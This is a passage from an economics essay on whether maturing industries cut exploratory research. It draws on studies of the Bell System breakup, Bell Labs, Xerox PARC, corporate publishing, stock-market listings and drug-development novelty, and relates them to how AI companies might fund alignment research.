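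In the life-cycle models' terms, a mature industry had become less mature, with more firms and more competition over what to make. If maturity suppresses exploration, exploration should have increased. Watzinger and Schnitzer tested this in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (2022), using patents filed between 1970 and 1990. They compared technical fields in which Bell had at least five patents from the decade before the lawsuit with closely related fields in which it had fewer. The two sets followed the same trend until 1982 and then diverged.

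Patenting by American inventors in Bell's fields rose by 19 percent relative to the comparison fields (95 percent confidence interval, 7 to 31 percent), or about 1,065 additional patents a year. Companies outside the Bell System accounted for the increase, since excluding all patents by Bell and its successors raises the estimate slightly, to 21 percent. About 63 percent of the increase came from firms that had patented before, many of them in closely related fields. Much of the new work therefore came from capable companies that Bell had been keeping out of the market.

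The patents also became more varied. The patent office sorts inventions into very narrow categories, and the number of categories with at least one new patent rose by 7 percent relative to the comparison fields. Inventors cited Bell's patents about a quarter less often. The wording of new patents also seemed to differ more from that of earlier ones, though this could be due to chance. Watzinger and Schnitzer conclude that the Bell System had tried too few approaches to telecommunications, despite having one of the best industrial laboratories in the world.

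Research spending by other telecommunications companies also jumped, from about 4 to about 6 percent of sales in 1983. This suggests that research itself increased, and that patents did not rise only because competitors had more reason to protect their inventions. The break-up of Standard Oil in 1911 had a similar effect, raising oil-related patents by 15 percent.

The break-up's effect on Bell's own research is harder to measure, because there was only one Bell System. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared Bell with a weighted mix of IBM (49 percent), Kodak (40 percent) and General Electric (11 percent), whose combined patent counts had tracked Bell's before 1982. Compared with this mix, Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year, a decrease of 24 percent. Compared with a different mix of companies, they filed about 16 more patents a year that ended up among the most cited tenth in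 their field, an increase of 37 percent.

These estimates depend heavily on which companies are in the comparison. For example, the government dropped its antitrust case against IBM on the day it announced the AT&T settlement, and the end of that case may have changed IBM's patenting.

The break-up study shows that the industry explored more ways of building telecommunications equipment after 1984. But it counts patents, and much basic physics never leads to one, so it cannot show whether the industry as a whole did more or less long-term science.

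### The slow end of basic physics

On the day of the break-up, the *New York Times* predicted that new technology would advance faster but that Bell Labs might lose money and turn to short-term product development. Its funding did not fall immediately. Noll (1987), in *Bell system R&D activities*, found no major change in staff or funding, though he worried that competition would make the laboratory more secretive and its funding less stable. *Fortune*, quoted by Watzinger and Schnitzer, reported that AT&T's annual research budget grew from about $2 billion at the break-up to about $2.7 billion in 1988, and that Bell Labs still spent about a tenth of its budget on basic research.

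However, AT&T had lost the arrangement that made this spending easy. In *The future of AT&T Bell Labs and telecommunications research*, Noll (1991) argued that it was no longer fair for the company to pay for most of the American industry's research. He proposed a national research institute funded by a tax on every telephone company's revenue. The tax would have replaced the old hidden charge on telephone bills with an open one that all competitors paid.

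Bell Labs' priorities changed before its size did. By 1989 its president, Ian Ross, was saying that ideas were becoming products about 30 percent faster. In the early 1990s managers strengthened software and networking and cut back robotics and areas of physics such as superconductivity. The balance of physical science to software and networking went from 80–20 to 50–50. About half the researchers joined business units on projects that had deadlines and milestones, and many experienced scientists left for universities.

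In 1996 AT&T split again and put most of Bell Labs into a new equipment company, Lucent Technologies. Some unusual research continued after the move. MIT Technology Review describes a laboratory of about 140 people where nearly half the work was aimed more than 20 years ahead. One scientist there mapped dark matter, and another studied how slugs remember smells. But managers now expected scientists to help with practical problems when needed, and the slug researcher had also helped invent an electronic nose that could identify vegetables at a supermarket checkout.

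The deepest cuts came after the telecommunications market collapsed in 2000 and 2001. *Bell Labs Research Regroups as Parent Lucent Shrinks* (Physics Today, October 2001) reports that about 60 people were doing basic research in the physical sciences, down from about 110 a few years earlier and 300 to 400 in the late 1970s. The total number of researchers had halved in two years, to about 600. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. In August 2008, *Nature* reported that only four scientists remained in fundamental physics, according to *Staff says Bell Labs has ended basic physics research* (Laser Focus World, 2008).

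Exploratory science at Bell Labs lasted for about six decades in a mature industry with one dominant firm, and it shrank after competitors arrived. This is the opposite of what the simple version of the maturation claim implies. A better explanation is that AT&T's guaranteed income protected the research until the break-up. Bell Labs then depended on the fortunes of a company in a volatile market, and a financial crisis finally ended its physics research.

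Bell is also a poor guide to other mature industries. Most end up with several large firms competing on price, and few have a regulator that lets firms pass research costs on to customers. AI companies have no such regulator. Bell's products fit the maturation claim better than its science does, because the company was slow to offer customers anything new until it had rivals.

The break-up also does not explain the whole decline. Physics Today mentions similar cuts at IBM, General Electric and Xerox, none of which the government had broken up. Large American companies generally retreated from science in these decades, so Bell Labs would probably have lost some of its physicists anyway.

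### Xerox PARC and the inventions that did not fit

In 1970 Xerox had a near-monopoly, though no regulator guaranteed its income. Its patents protected the plain-paper copier, and it leased most of its machines, charging for each copy. PARC was on the other side of the country from the copier business, and its researchers had wide freedom to imagine the office of the future.

One of them was Gary Starkweather, an engineer who had started work on a laser printer at Xerox's older laboratory near Rochester, New York. His managers there discouraged the project, so he moved to PARC in 1971 to continue it. A copier forms an image of a paper original on a light-sensitive drum, which transfers it to a blank sheet. Starkweather used a laser to draw the image on the drum from computer data. Xerox started selling a large laser printer, the 9700, in 1977, and laser printing became a very profitable business.

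PARC's computer scientists built the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a graphical screen, in 1973. They also developed Ethernet, a way of connecting computers in an office. Xerox tried to sell this work in its Star workstation of 1981, which had windows, icons and a network connection, but each one cost more than $16,000 and buyers needed other expensive equipment. Apple, whose engineers had seen PARC's work in 1979, brought out the Macintosh in 1984 for $2,495. Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of Ethernet, had left to found the networking company 3Com, and two other PARC researchers founded Adobe.

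Xerox recognised the value of the laser printer and earned a great deal from it, which does not fit well with the popular account that its managers were copier salesmen who did not understand what PARC had invented. The printer used the copier's drum and toner, and Xerox could sell it to the same large customers and charge by the page. The personal computer needed a different kind of customer, a much lower price and software from other companies.

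The 35 technology ventures that emerged from Xerox's research centres between 1979 and 1998 are a better test. Xerox left the earliest ones largely to themselves, then made arrangements case by case, and later set up an internal venture capital operation. Eventually it kept only the ventures that fitted its strategy. Its managers deliberately used the ventures to withdraw from areas they considered marginal, rather than simply overlooking the technologies, and so gave up most of the value that some of the ventures later created.

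Chesbrough and Rosenbloom (2002) studied why the managers judged some of the ventures so badly. Xerox assessed the ventures' technical potential in terms of its own business model. The ventures that succeeded used business models that came to differ substantially from Xerox's, while those that failed did little to search for a new one. In these cases, the managers mistakenly evaluated a new technology by the standards of a very successful old one. March described the same problem in an organisation that becomes so good at one method that it cannot see the value of another.

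The comparison may reverse cause and effect for some of the successful companies, because a venture that is doing well has more time and money to change its business model. The record also omits ideas that nobody thought were worth starting a company for.

Chesbrough, in *The governance and performance of Xerox's technology spin-off companies*, describes a dilemma for parent companies. A new venture built on an uncertain technology needs room to experiment and adapt, but the controls that keep it coordinated with the parent company can restrict that room. Similarly, an AI company might give an alignment research team complete freedom to explore and then judge the results by how much they improve the current model.

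Xerox lost its hold on the copier market during the 1970s. In 1975 it settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its patents, and Japanese manufacturers soon took many of its customers. It nevertheless kept PARC as an internal laboratory for more than two decades. In 2002 it made PARC a subsidiary that also looked for outside clients. In 2023 it donated PARC to SRI International, a non-profit research institute. According to the market research firm Keypoint Intelligence, Xerox kept an agreement for SRI to do contract research for it.

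### What protected the research

The most obvious thing AT&T and Xerox had in common was market power, since both started their laboratories when they had few serious rivals and a large, dependable income. But market power cannot fully explain why they supported the laboratories, because Xerox kept PARC long after losing its dominance. Market power also had a drawback at AT&T, whose control of the telephone network kept other companies from trying their own ideas.

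PARC began exploratory research without regulation, so regulation is not necessary for such work. But it may help explain why exploration lasted so long at Bell Labs, where market downturns did little damage to the budget. After 1996 the laboratory depended on Lucent's sales, and it lost half its researchers because of a single market collapse. This explanation is only a reasonable guess, since it rests on a comparison of two laboratories.

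AT&T's research budget rose by about a third between the break-up and 1988, but Bell Labs was already under more pressure to turn ideas into products quickly. Slusher recalled that the goal shifted from "Do good physics" to helping the company, and later to finding outside money. The larger budget did not protect long-term work once managers expected faster results. Looking only at an AI company's spending could likewise mislead anyone tracking its exploratory research.

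At both companies, having a dominant customer helped some inventions and hindered others. Bell's operating companies bought nearly everything from Western Electric, so a useful invention in switching or transmission had a guaranteed market. Xerox's copier business did much the same for the laser printer. Inventions that the dominant customer did not want had poor prospects, even if they were valuable to others.

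Starkweather's move is the best evidence that individual managers matter. His project was unwelcome at one Xerox laboratory but supported when he took it to another, although the parent company, its market and its income had not changed. The managers at Bell Labs are harder to judge. Arno Penzias, who led its research through most of the changes of the early 1990s, was a Nobel laureate in physics, so he is unlikely to have cut back physics because he did not understand it. A likelier reason is that the laboratory's parent company now had competitors.

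Among today's AI developers, Google probably most resembles the Xerox of 1970, since it can pay for research out of a dominant older business. Companies that depend on investors and on sales of their latest models are closer to Lucent. If the comparison holds, a market downturn would threaten their exploratory research more than the industry's gradual maturation would. But the comparison covers only a few companies in very different businesses, so it deserves little weight without broader evidence.

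### Why famous laboratories are weak evidence

People still write about Bell Labs and PARC because researchers there made great discoveries. Suppose 100 companies each gave a group of talented scientists the same freedom, and five of the groups produced something extraordinary. Historians would study those five and find free researchers and long-term funding in each. Readers might then conclude that this combination usually works, even though it failed at the other 95 companies. The same bias affects accounts of a single laboratory. Many books cover the transistor, but few people have written about the thousands of patents that Bell was not using in 1934.

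There is also no good comparison for either laboratory. The two antitrust studies have proper comparison groups, but they compare patents in whole technical fields rather than the survival of exploratory research in one company. Measuring how market power or regulation affects exploration would require following all the corporate laboratories open in a given year, including the ones that found nothing, for decades.

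Prizes are poor evidence of when research at Bell Labs declined. Watzinger and Schnitzer mention four Nobel Prizes for work done there between 1982 and 1990 as a sign that the break-up did not end pathbreaking science at the lab. But some of that work must have begun under the old system, and recognition comes very late. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize recalls bygone era of big industry science* (2009) reported that two of the three winners of that year's physics prize had done their work at Bell Labs in 1969. The prize came 40 years after the work and a year after basic physics at the lab had all but ended.

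Contemporary accounts of Bell Labs vary with when they were written. In the late 1990s, when Lucent's share price had risen 430 percent in about two years, MIT Technology Review described a "remarkable resurgence" at the labs. By 2001 Lucent was halving its workforce. The accounts also differ in what they count as research. In 2008, former employees were calling basic physics at Bell Labs dead, while the labs' vice president of research told Feder that about 20 percent of the 850 staff did "undirected research". They could both be right, since undirected research could be in computer science or networking rather than physics.

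Testimony can also be biased. Physics Today reported in 2001 that scientists and managers who spoke with a press officer in the room, as Lucent required, were more cheerful than those who spoke alone and mostly anonymously. Much of what people know about PARC comes from the memories of its former researchers, some of whom became rich or famous by developing its ideas elsewhere. They know best what happened, but they also have reason to remember that their managers didn't understand them.

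## Statistical studies of firms and their research

Economists have followed thousands of companies, most of them never famous for research, through their scientific articles, patents, share prices and survey returns.

### The fall in company science

Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, studied 4,608 companies on the American stock market that did R&D and obtained at least one patent between 1980 and 2006. In a database of journals and conference proceedings in the natural sciences and engineering, they found 452,297 articles with at least one author at these companies or their subsidiaries. Only 55 percent of the companies published anything. They treat articles as a measure of research and patents as a measure of development.

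Among those that did, the average number of articles a year fell by about 60 percent over the period, while the average number of patents roughly doubled. Much of the fall in articles came from new companies that published little. To remove this effect, Arora and colleagues compared each company with its own earlier record, and found that publications still fell by about 20 percent a decade. Companies that were already publishing in the early 1980s cut back by about 25 percent a decade, typically from 19 articles a year to about 14.

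The companies mainly cut back on their best science. They published about a third fewer articles in the most influential quarter of journals, but about as many as before in the least influential quarter. Unlike companies in most other industries, drug and energy companies published more articles overall, but even they published fewer in the top journals.

Whether IBM's scientific output declined depends on the starting year. Its scientists published 594 articles in 1981, 1,212 in 1992 and 602 in 2006, so output halved after 1992 but ended near its 1981 level. The company's patents rose throughout, from 384 in 1980 to 3,626 in 2006.

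These results concern the amount of science each company does, not just science's share of the research budget. Klepper's model predicts only that the share falls. If company science behaves like the product research in that model, established companies cut back more than the model can explain.

### What science was worth to investors and buyers

Companies might do less science because it has become more expensive or because it has become less useful to them. To distinguish these explanations, Arora and colleagues looked at the value of the scientific knowledge that companies already had. That value should rise if new science has become more expensive, because existing knowledge would be harder to replace, and fall if science has become less useful.

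Among companies with established research programmes, those with 10 percent more accumulated publications had a stock market value about 0.6 percent higher in the 1980s, but only about 0.2 percent higher by 2000. The value associated with one publication fell from about $900,000 to $295,000, while the value associated with patents did not fall. These are correlations, so they do not mean that one more article would have added $900,000 to a company's value, but rising costs do not easily explain the decline. Rising salaries, at least, are an unlikely cause, because the pay advantage of people with doctorates in science and engineering hardly changed between 1973 and 2006.

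The prices of 26,884 company takeovers show a similar pattern. In the first half of the period, buyers paid noticeably more for companies with a larger stock of publications. In the second half, they still paid extra for patents but not for publications. Scientists at companies bought between 1985 and 1996 kept publishing at the same rate after the takeover, but those at companies bought between 1997 and 2004 published about a third less. Only 836 of the purchased companies had published anything, so the evidence on prices is thinner than the number of takeovers suggests.

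Arora and colleagues doubt that most of the fall in publishing came from companies doing as much science as before but keeping more of it secret. A secretive company should hold back its applied results first, since rivals can use those soonest, but most of the missing articles were of the kind that appears in basic science journals. A buyer should also pay for scientific skill even if it never intends to publish the results. They also cite official statistics showing that basic and applied research together fell from 28 percent of business R&D in 1985 to 21 percent in 2009.

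The official statistics are weaker evidence than they appear, because some of the decline between 1985 and 2009 may be an artefact of a change in classification. According to the technical notes to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *National Patterns of R&D Resources* (2026), the agency changed how it classified business R&D from 1998 onward, which lowered the share it counted as basic. In the center's figures for all American R&D, published in *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, development rose from 61 percent of the total in 1997 to 64 percent in 1998. The article counts do not depend on this classification.

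It is still unclear why science became less valuable to companies. Arora and colleagues discuss foreign competition, narrower product ranges, impatient shareholders and the growing supply of inventions from outside, but do not test any of these explanations. Narrower product ranges would fit Nelson's argument that a diversified company has more uses for an unpredictable discovery. Impatient shareholders are a less convincing explanation, because in a separate European sample from 1997 to 2007, unlisted companies cut their publications about as fast as listed ones. Arora and colleagues did rule out the possibility that industry no longer needed science. Company patents cited scientific articles in a rising share of their citations, and the average age of those articles stayed at about ten years throughout the period.

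A decline in federal funding may also have contributed. According to the center's figures, federal funding for business R&D fell by 60 percent after inflation between 1987 and 2002. Much of that money had paid for defence equipment, so the effect of the decline on scientific publishing is uncertain.

Arora, Belenzon and Lia Sheer tested another explanation in a 2021 paper. They traced which patents cited about 800,000 company publications from 1980 to 2015. Companies did more research when their own inventions drew on it, and less when their rivals' inventions did. A company that publishes a discovery may help a competitor take its customers, so it has to weigh its own use of the discovery against the competitor's.

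Fear of helping rivals should discourage alignment research less than capability research. A company may lose sales if a competitor uses its discovery about training faster models. It loses little if the competitor uses the company's method for detecting deception in models, and it becomes safer from a disaster that would hurt the whole industry. Having less to fear from rivals is still a weak reason to pay for alignment research, and a company that sells safety as an advantage over its rivals might prefer to keep its methods secret.

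### Calendar time and the age of an industry

Scientific research by companies declined between 1980 and 2006, but this does not show that industries do less science as they mature. The decline happened at about the same time in chemicals, machinery, telecommunications and electronics, which were at very different stages of development. If maturation were the cause, research should have declined earlier in the older industries. The simultaneous decline suggests causes that affected all four in those years, such as foreign competition or the 1980 Bayh-Dole Act, which encouraged American universities to patent and license their discoveries.

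A test of maturation's effects has to compare young and old industries in the same years, or follow each industry as it ages. McGahan and Silverman (2001), in *How does innovative activity change as industries mature?*, used patents to test the life-cycle claims that innovation declines as industries mature and that it shifts from products to processes. They found no general decline in mature industries and no general shift to process inventions, which is evidence against the Abernathy-Utterback model as a rule for all industries.

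This result is compatible with the decline in company science, because a company can patent more every year while it closes the laboratory that did its basic physics. Arora and colleagues also found that patenting doubled while publications fell.

Patents are also an imperfect measure of innovation, especially for comparing industries. Agarwal (1998) lists several problems. The patent office sorts inventions by technical function, not by the industry that uses them, so researchers have to guess which patents belong to which industry. Industries also differ in how readily they patent, because a patent reveals the invention to rivals. A simple count of patents gives a trivial one the same weight as an important one. Companies often keep process improvements secret, since competitors cannot see inside their factories, so a shift toward process research could leave few traces in patent records.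 The United States also strengthened patent rights in the 1980s, which gave companies reason to patent more even if they invented no more.

Publications have a different defect. Some report routine work, such as clinical trials that drug companies publish to persuade doctors to prescribe their products, while engineers who spend three years on a strange design that fails may publish nothing. Neither measure captures exploration directly. The decline in top-journal articles is probably the closest of these measures, since influential science is usually hard to predict. But it covers 26 years in which most industries changed for reasons unrelated to their age, so it is better evidence that large companies can withdraw from long-term research than that maturity causes them to.

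### Listing on the stock market

Many companies first sell shares to the public as they grow. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) examines how this affects their research. Comparing a company's research before and after its listing would be misleading, because companies tend to list at a favourable moment, perhaps just after a breakthrough. Their later work would probably look less impressive even without a listing.

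Bernstein therefore compared companies that listed with companies that applied to list but withdrew and stayed private. The two groups were at similar stages of development, but a company might have withdrawn because its research was going badly. To address this, Bernstein used changes in the NASDAQ, a stock index with many technology companies, in the two months after each application. Companies were more likely to withdraw when the index fell sharply. A two-month market swing should have nothing to do with the quality of a single company's research over the next five years, so it works somewhat like a lottery that decides which companies list.

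The main risk in this design is that a falling market might harm research other than through its effect on the decision to list. Bernstein compared companies that had applied to list in the same year, and judged each patent against others from the same year and technical field, so a slump across a whole field should not distort the result. Market swings over periods of the same length at other times, when they could not affect the decision to list, had no relation to later innovation.

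Going public reduced the citations to a company's patents by about 40 percent over the following five years, but did not change the number of patents. Bernstein concludes that newly public companies moved toward more conventional projects.

Some of the decline occurred because important inventors became more likely to leave after a company went public. Newly listed companies also produced more spin-offs, which suggests that some of those inventors started businesses. The patents of inventors who stayed fell in quality too, by 48 percent according to the think tank Third Way. The companies made up for part of the loss by hiring new inventors. They also bought other companies, and within five years purchased patents accounted for almost a third of their portfolios. The purchased patents were of higher quality than those the companies produced themselves.

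Managers may have avoided unusual projects because shareholders find them hard to judge, and the managers feared losing their jobs. In an earlier draft of the study, Bernstein (2011) reports that quality fell less, and fewer inventors left, when the chief executive also chaired the board and was therefore harder to dismiss. The inventors may also have lost motivation once they could sell their shares. Or the companies may have already finished their most inventive work and used the new money to bring it to market, in which case the fall in quality would not be a sign of bad management.

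The results apply best to companies whose decision could have gone either way, because only those would change their plans after two bad months in the market. One market crash also strongly influences the results, since almost a third of the withdrawn applications from 1985 to 2003 came in 2000, when the dot-com bubble burst (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2013).

If the study's findings apply to an AI company that goes public, its internal research would become more conventional, some of its most inventive researchers would leave, and it would buy smaller companies more often. The findings give no reason to expect a fall in the total amount of research. They are also a weak guide to alignment research, little of which leads to patents. After going public, a company might protect speculative alignment work because it expects regulators to ask for it, or cut it first because it brings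 in no revenue.

The effect might also be smaller than 40 percent at the largest AI companies. They have already raised large sums privately, so going public would change their access to money less than it did for the companies in the sample. Some have also let employees sell shares before any listing, so some newly rich researchers may already have left. The finding about chief executives suggests that voting rules that protect managers from shareholders could also reduce the effect, if the managers want to use that freedom for exploration.

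### Spending on basic research

Arora and colleagues' data end in 2006, and official surveys show that American businesses have since spent much more on basic research. *Businesses spent $341 billion on R&D performed in US in 2014* (2016) reports that 6 percent of that total went to basic research, which is about $20 billion. *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, puts basic research at $43 billion in 2023. Prices rose by a little over a quarter over that period, so spending on basic research grew by at least half after inflation.

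The share did not recover. In 2023, basic research was again 6 percent of business R&D, and basic and applied research together made up 21 percent, the same as in 2009. Companies stopped shifting their budgets from research to development and spent more on both as their budgets grew. Total business R&D reached $765 billion in 2024, according to SSTI's *Useful Stats*.

In 2023, some companies stopped reporting spending that did not meet the survey's definition of R&D. This lowered the total for that year, so the figures for 2014 and 2023 are not perfectly comparable. Companies also decide for themselves what to call basic research.

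The center's industry figures, in *Domestic R&D paid for and performed by the company*, cover only research that companies paid for themselves. This included $36.9 billion of basic research in 2023, of which drug companies accounted for 40 percent. The information industry, which includes software and data processing, accounted for 13 percent, although it spent much more than the drug companies on R&D overall.

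| Industry, 2023 | Own R&D ($ billion) | Basic research ($ billion) | Basic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and medicines | 114.2 | 14.6 | 12.8% |
| Motor vehicles and parts | 30.5 | 2.6 | 8.6% |
| Aerospace | 15.0 | 0.6 | 4.1% |
| Data processing and hosting | 52.8 | 2.1 | 3.9% |
| Software publishing | 51.5 | 1.5 | 3.0% |
| Semiconductors and components | 46.7 | 1.3 | 2.9% |
| All industries | 635.5 | 36.9 | 5.8% |

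The amount for semiconductors is uncertain, since more than half of it comes from adjustments for companies that did not respond. But the overall ranking does not fit well with the idea that research narrows as an industry ages. Car making is far older than software publishing, yet car companies report almost three times as large a share of basic research. The drug industry is also old, and few other industries depend on new science as much as it depends on new biology. An industry's products seem to matter at least as much as its age. These figures cover a single year, so they do not show which industries caused the growth since 2014.

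Large companies devote a smaller share of their R&D to basic research but spend more on it in total. Companies with 10 to 19 employees put about 10 percent of their R&D into basic research, or $0.5 billion. Those with at least 25,000 employees put in about 3 percent, or $7.9 billion. This roughly matches what Klepper's model and Akcigit and Kerr's model predict, if basic research resembles product research or exploration. However, the center had to estimate much of the figure for the largest companies, and small and large companies are in different industries, so size may not be the cause.

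The official figures for AI are too coarse to answer the question. American businesses spent $65 billion on AI research and development in 2023, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026). The industry figures do not separate AI from other software or list safety research separately.

### Where the science went

National totals suggest that other institutions took over the scientific work that large companies may have given up after 1980. Federal money for university R&D tripled between 1980 and 2006, from $11.0 billion to $33.6 billion in 2017 dollars. Basic research in the country as a whole also roughly tripled, even as scientists at large companies published less.

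Universities still do the largest share of American basic research, 46.7 percent in 2023 compared with 33.1 percent for businesses, according to ITIF's *Why University Research Is Crucial to US Competitiveness* (2025). Inventors draw heavily on university research. The National Science Board counted about 642,000 citations to scientific articles in American patents issued in 2024. Of these, 29 percent were to articles from American universities and 7 percent to articles from American businesses. Most of the rest were to articles by foreign authors.

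Companies paid for little of this growth. Businesses spend 99 percent of their research money on work done inside businesses, according to the university association AAU. Federal agencies paid for 55 percent of university R&D in fiscal year 2024, Andrews reports in *University Investments in Research Continue to Grow, According to New Data*. As science moved out of company laboratories, its funding came to depend less on company profits and more on politics.

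Research also moved to smaller firms. Arora and colleagues quote figures showing that companies with more than 10,000 employees did 73 percent of privately funded industrial R&D in 1985 and 51 percent in 2008. In a survey of American companies that had introduced new products between 2007 and 2009, 49 percent said their most important new product had come from an outside source. Arora and colleagues describe a division of labour in which universities do the science, start-ups turn it into inventions, and large companies develop and sell the products.

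Start-ups may be poorly suited to long-term science, however, because buyers no longer pay extra for publications. A start-up with a promising discovery has to keep going until it has a patent or a product to sell, which takes more money, increases the risk of failure, and may deter some founders from starting. The number of new companies based on licensed university technology fell from 1,125 in 2020 to 951 in 2024, according to the National Science Board.

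Some research is hard to move out of large companies. Arora and colleagues point out that small firms may lack the resources for some projects, and that others need several kinds of expertise that only a large company has in one place. University researchers may also be far from the people who could use their results. In alignment, interpretability would be harder to move out of AI companies than agent foundations, because much of it needs access to the most capable models.

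Companies also need their own scientists to benefit from science done elsewhere, as Cohen and Levinthal argued. In Arora and colleagues' data, companies that published research cited more and more science in their patents, while companies that published nothing did not. Large companies may be cutting their research to the minimum they need to follow outside work, and Arora and colleagues warn that those that cut too deeply might lose this ability permanently.

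## Drug development and semiconductors over several decades

In the official figures for 2023, drug companies' reported share of basic research was more than four times that of chip makers. Both industries have decades of records, and the cost of each further advance has risen steeply in both. Economists have also followed thousands of drug projects from the laboratory to approval or failure, and this evidence shows how companies treat risky ideas more directly than article counts can.

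### Fewer new drugs for the money

In 2012, drug industry analyst Jack Scannell and three co-authors published *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*. According to Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*, they found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of R&D had halved about every nine years since 1950. At that rate, the same money bought about a hundredth as many new drugs in 2010 as in 1950. They named the pattern Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. Moore's law describes the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip.

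The number of new drugs per dollar fell mostly because spending rose. Munos (2009) matched the roughly 1,200 new drugs approved in the United States since 1950 to the companies that introduced them, and found that the companies' output had stayed essentially constant. If output is constant and the number of drugs per dollar halves every nine years, spending must double every nine years, which is growth of about 8 percent a year.

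Scannell's group proposed four main causes. A new drug has to beat the best existing ones, many of which are now cheap generics. Regulators demand more evidence after each safety disaster and rarely relax the rules later. Companies hired and spent freely when they were profitable. They also put too much faith in industrial methods, such as testing huge collections of molecules against a single protein, which sped up the early steps without improving the odds that a drug would succeed in patients.

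None of the four causes is mainly about companies avoiding risk. The first two would raise costs for even the boldest company. Competing with old drugs resembles the earlier example based on Manso's model, in which a new method became a worse bet only because the known one had improved. The fourth cause is closer to March's drift toward exploitation, since companies favoured a step whose progress they could measure.

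The decline stopped around 2010. *Breaking Eroom's law*, a 2020 article that Scannell co-wrote, reported a modest recovery in new drugs per dollar and linked it partly to better evidence about which biological targets matter and partly to more drugs for rare diseases. In a later essay for the OECD, Scannell still interpreted the data as pointing to declining productivity, so a decade of better results has not settled the question.

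### New molecules and near-copies

To find out whether companies had become more timid, researchers need to know how unusual each drug was when work on it began. Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou (2021), in *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, measured this from chemical structure. They broke each molecule into small fragments, then compared two molecules by dividing the number of fragments they share by the number of distinct fragments across both. If two molecules have 50 fragments each and share 45, they have 55 distinct fragments between them, so their similarity is 45/55, or 0.82. A drug counts as more novel if it is less similar to the closest earlier candidate that had reached human trials.

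Statins, which lower cholesterol, are a good example. Mevacor, the first that US regulators approved, scored only 0.25 for similarity to earlier drugs. Pravachol scored 0.61 and Zocor 0.82 because both resemble Mevacor. The measure is imperfect, since Crestor and Lipitor have different structures but doctors often treat them as interchangeable. But it credits a company for an unusual drug even if the drug later fails.

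More than 15 percent of new candidates scored above 0.8 for similarity to earlier ones. *Developing Novel Drugs* (2018), an earlier version of the study, reports that the proportion scoring at least 0.9 doubled between 1999 and 2014. This looks like the narrowing that the maturation claim predicts, but some increase would occur even if chemists were as inventive as ever, because later candidates have more predecessors to resemble. The measure also leaves out biologics, drugs made from proteins, cells or tissues, which account for about a fifth of drug development and a growing share of its new ideas. Some of the exploration may have moved there.

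Novel drug candidates are riskier but more valuable. Among candidates of similar age for the same disease and from the same company, a candidate one standard deviation more novel was 4.4 percentage points less likely to win approval, compared with an average approval rate of 18 percent. Its patents were worth about 10 percent more, judging by how the company's share price moved when the patent office granted them. That value already accounts for the chance of failure, so companies seemed to be passing up good investments.

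The simplest explanation would be that chemists had run out of promising new molecules. Krieger and colleagues tested this explanation using Medicare Part D, which Congress passed in 2003. It greatly increased what the American public health insurance programme for older people paid for prescription drugs. Companies that sold drugs to older people could expect more income, especially if their patents had many years left.

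A bigger market also encourages companies to develop drugs for older people, so the researchers had to separate the effect of extra cash from the effect of extra demand. Suppose companies A and B each sell two drugs, one that earns 75 percent of its revenue from older patients and one that earns 50 percent. Each company has one patent about to expire and one with years to run. A's long-lived patent covers the first drug, and B's covers the second. The two companies face the same new opportunities and have equally old products, but A will earn more of the extra revenue. On the study's scale, A's exposure is 0.75/(0.75 + 0.50) = 0.6 and B's is 0.4.

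Companies with more exposure developed more new drugs, and most of the additional drugs were chemically novel. A 10 percent increase in R&D spending was associated with 10 to 16 percent more novel candidates but at most 3 percent more near-copies. The new drugs were for patients of all ages, including children, which suggests that the companies were responding to the cash rather than to the larger market for older patients. Promising new molecules were already available before the companies received the cash.

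Krieger and colleagues attribute the earlier caution to fear of future shortages. A company that bets on an unusual drug and loses may have to raise money from outside investors on poor terms, so it chooses safer projects even while it has money in the bank. The response came from companies with low cash reserves, while those with large reserves hardly changed what they did. Secure income protected exploration at the companies that responded, much as regulated telephone charges did at Bell Labs.

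Dranove, Garthwaite and Hermosilla, in *Expected Profits and the Scientific Novelty of Innovation*, studied the same Medicare change and found little evidence that higher demand led companies to try scientific approaches nobody had used before. The two results are compatible because Dranove and colleagues examined how companies respond to higher expected sales of a certain kind of drug, while Krieger and colleagues examined how they respond to having more money to risk. The studies also define novelty differently, which may explain most of the difference in their results. Together, they suggest that a larger market for AI safety products would encourage unusual research less than a dependable income for the people doing it would.

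Large companies pursued novel drugs more often than small ones did. Novel candidates made up 56 percent of projects at companies with more than 20 approved drugs, compared with 47 percent at companies with none. Akcigit and Kerr's model predicts the opposite. The gap was wider among drugs that companies developed themselves, so large companies were not just buying novelty from smaller ones. Small firms are often more vulnerable to a single failure, which may outweigh the freedom of having no existing products to protect.

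Companies also undervalue what others learn from an unusual project. *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) found that novel drug candidates were less likely than incremental ones to reach approval but more likely to inspire later drugs that succeeded. Companies seemed to care more about how well they could judge a project in advance than about what it would teach them. Much of the knowledge goes to competitors anyway, as Nelson and March would have expected.

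### Small firms and their buyers

Early drug discovery has moved steadily to small biotechnology companies. Many start with a finding from a university laboratory and money from investors, and hope to sell the drug or the company to a larger firm before the most expensive trials. According to IQVIA, a health data company, small companies had about 65 percent of the molecules in development in 2021, up from about a third in 2001. These figures are not their share of approved drugs, since many of the projects will fail or be sold before approval.

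This arrangement depends on buyers, and a buyer may not want the drug to succeed. Questcor had a monopoly with its drug for infantile spasms and other rare conditions. In 2013 it bought the American rights to Synacthen, a potential rival, and never developed it. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) set out to measure how common such deals are. The logic extends Arrow's replacement effect. A company that gains little from a better product may still profit greatly by keeping others from selling it.

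The study followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies. A project overlapped with the buyer's business if the buyer already had a drug, on sale or in development, that treated the same kind of illness and worked in the same way. Overlapping projects were 23.4 percent less likely to continue after the purchase than other acquired projects, though the two groups had looked alike beforehand. The gap came mainly from the buyers with the most to lose, which were those in markets with few competitors and those whose own patents had a long time to run.

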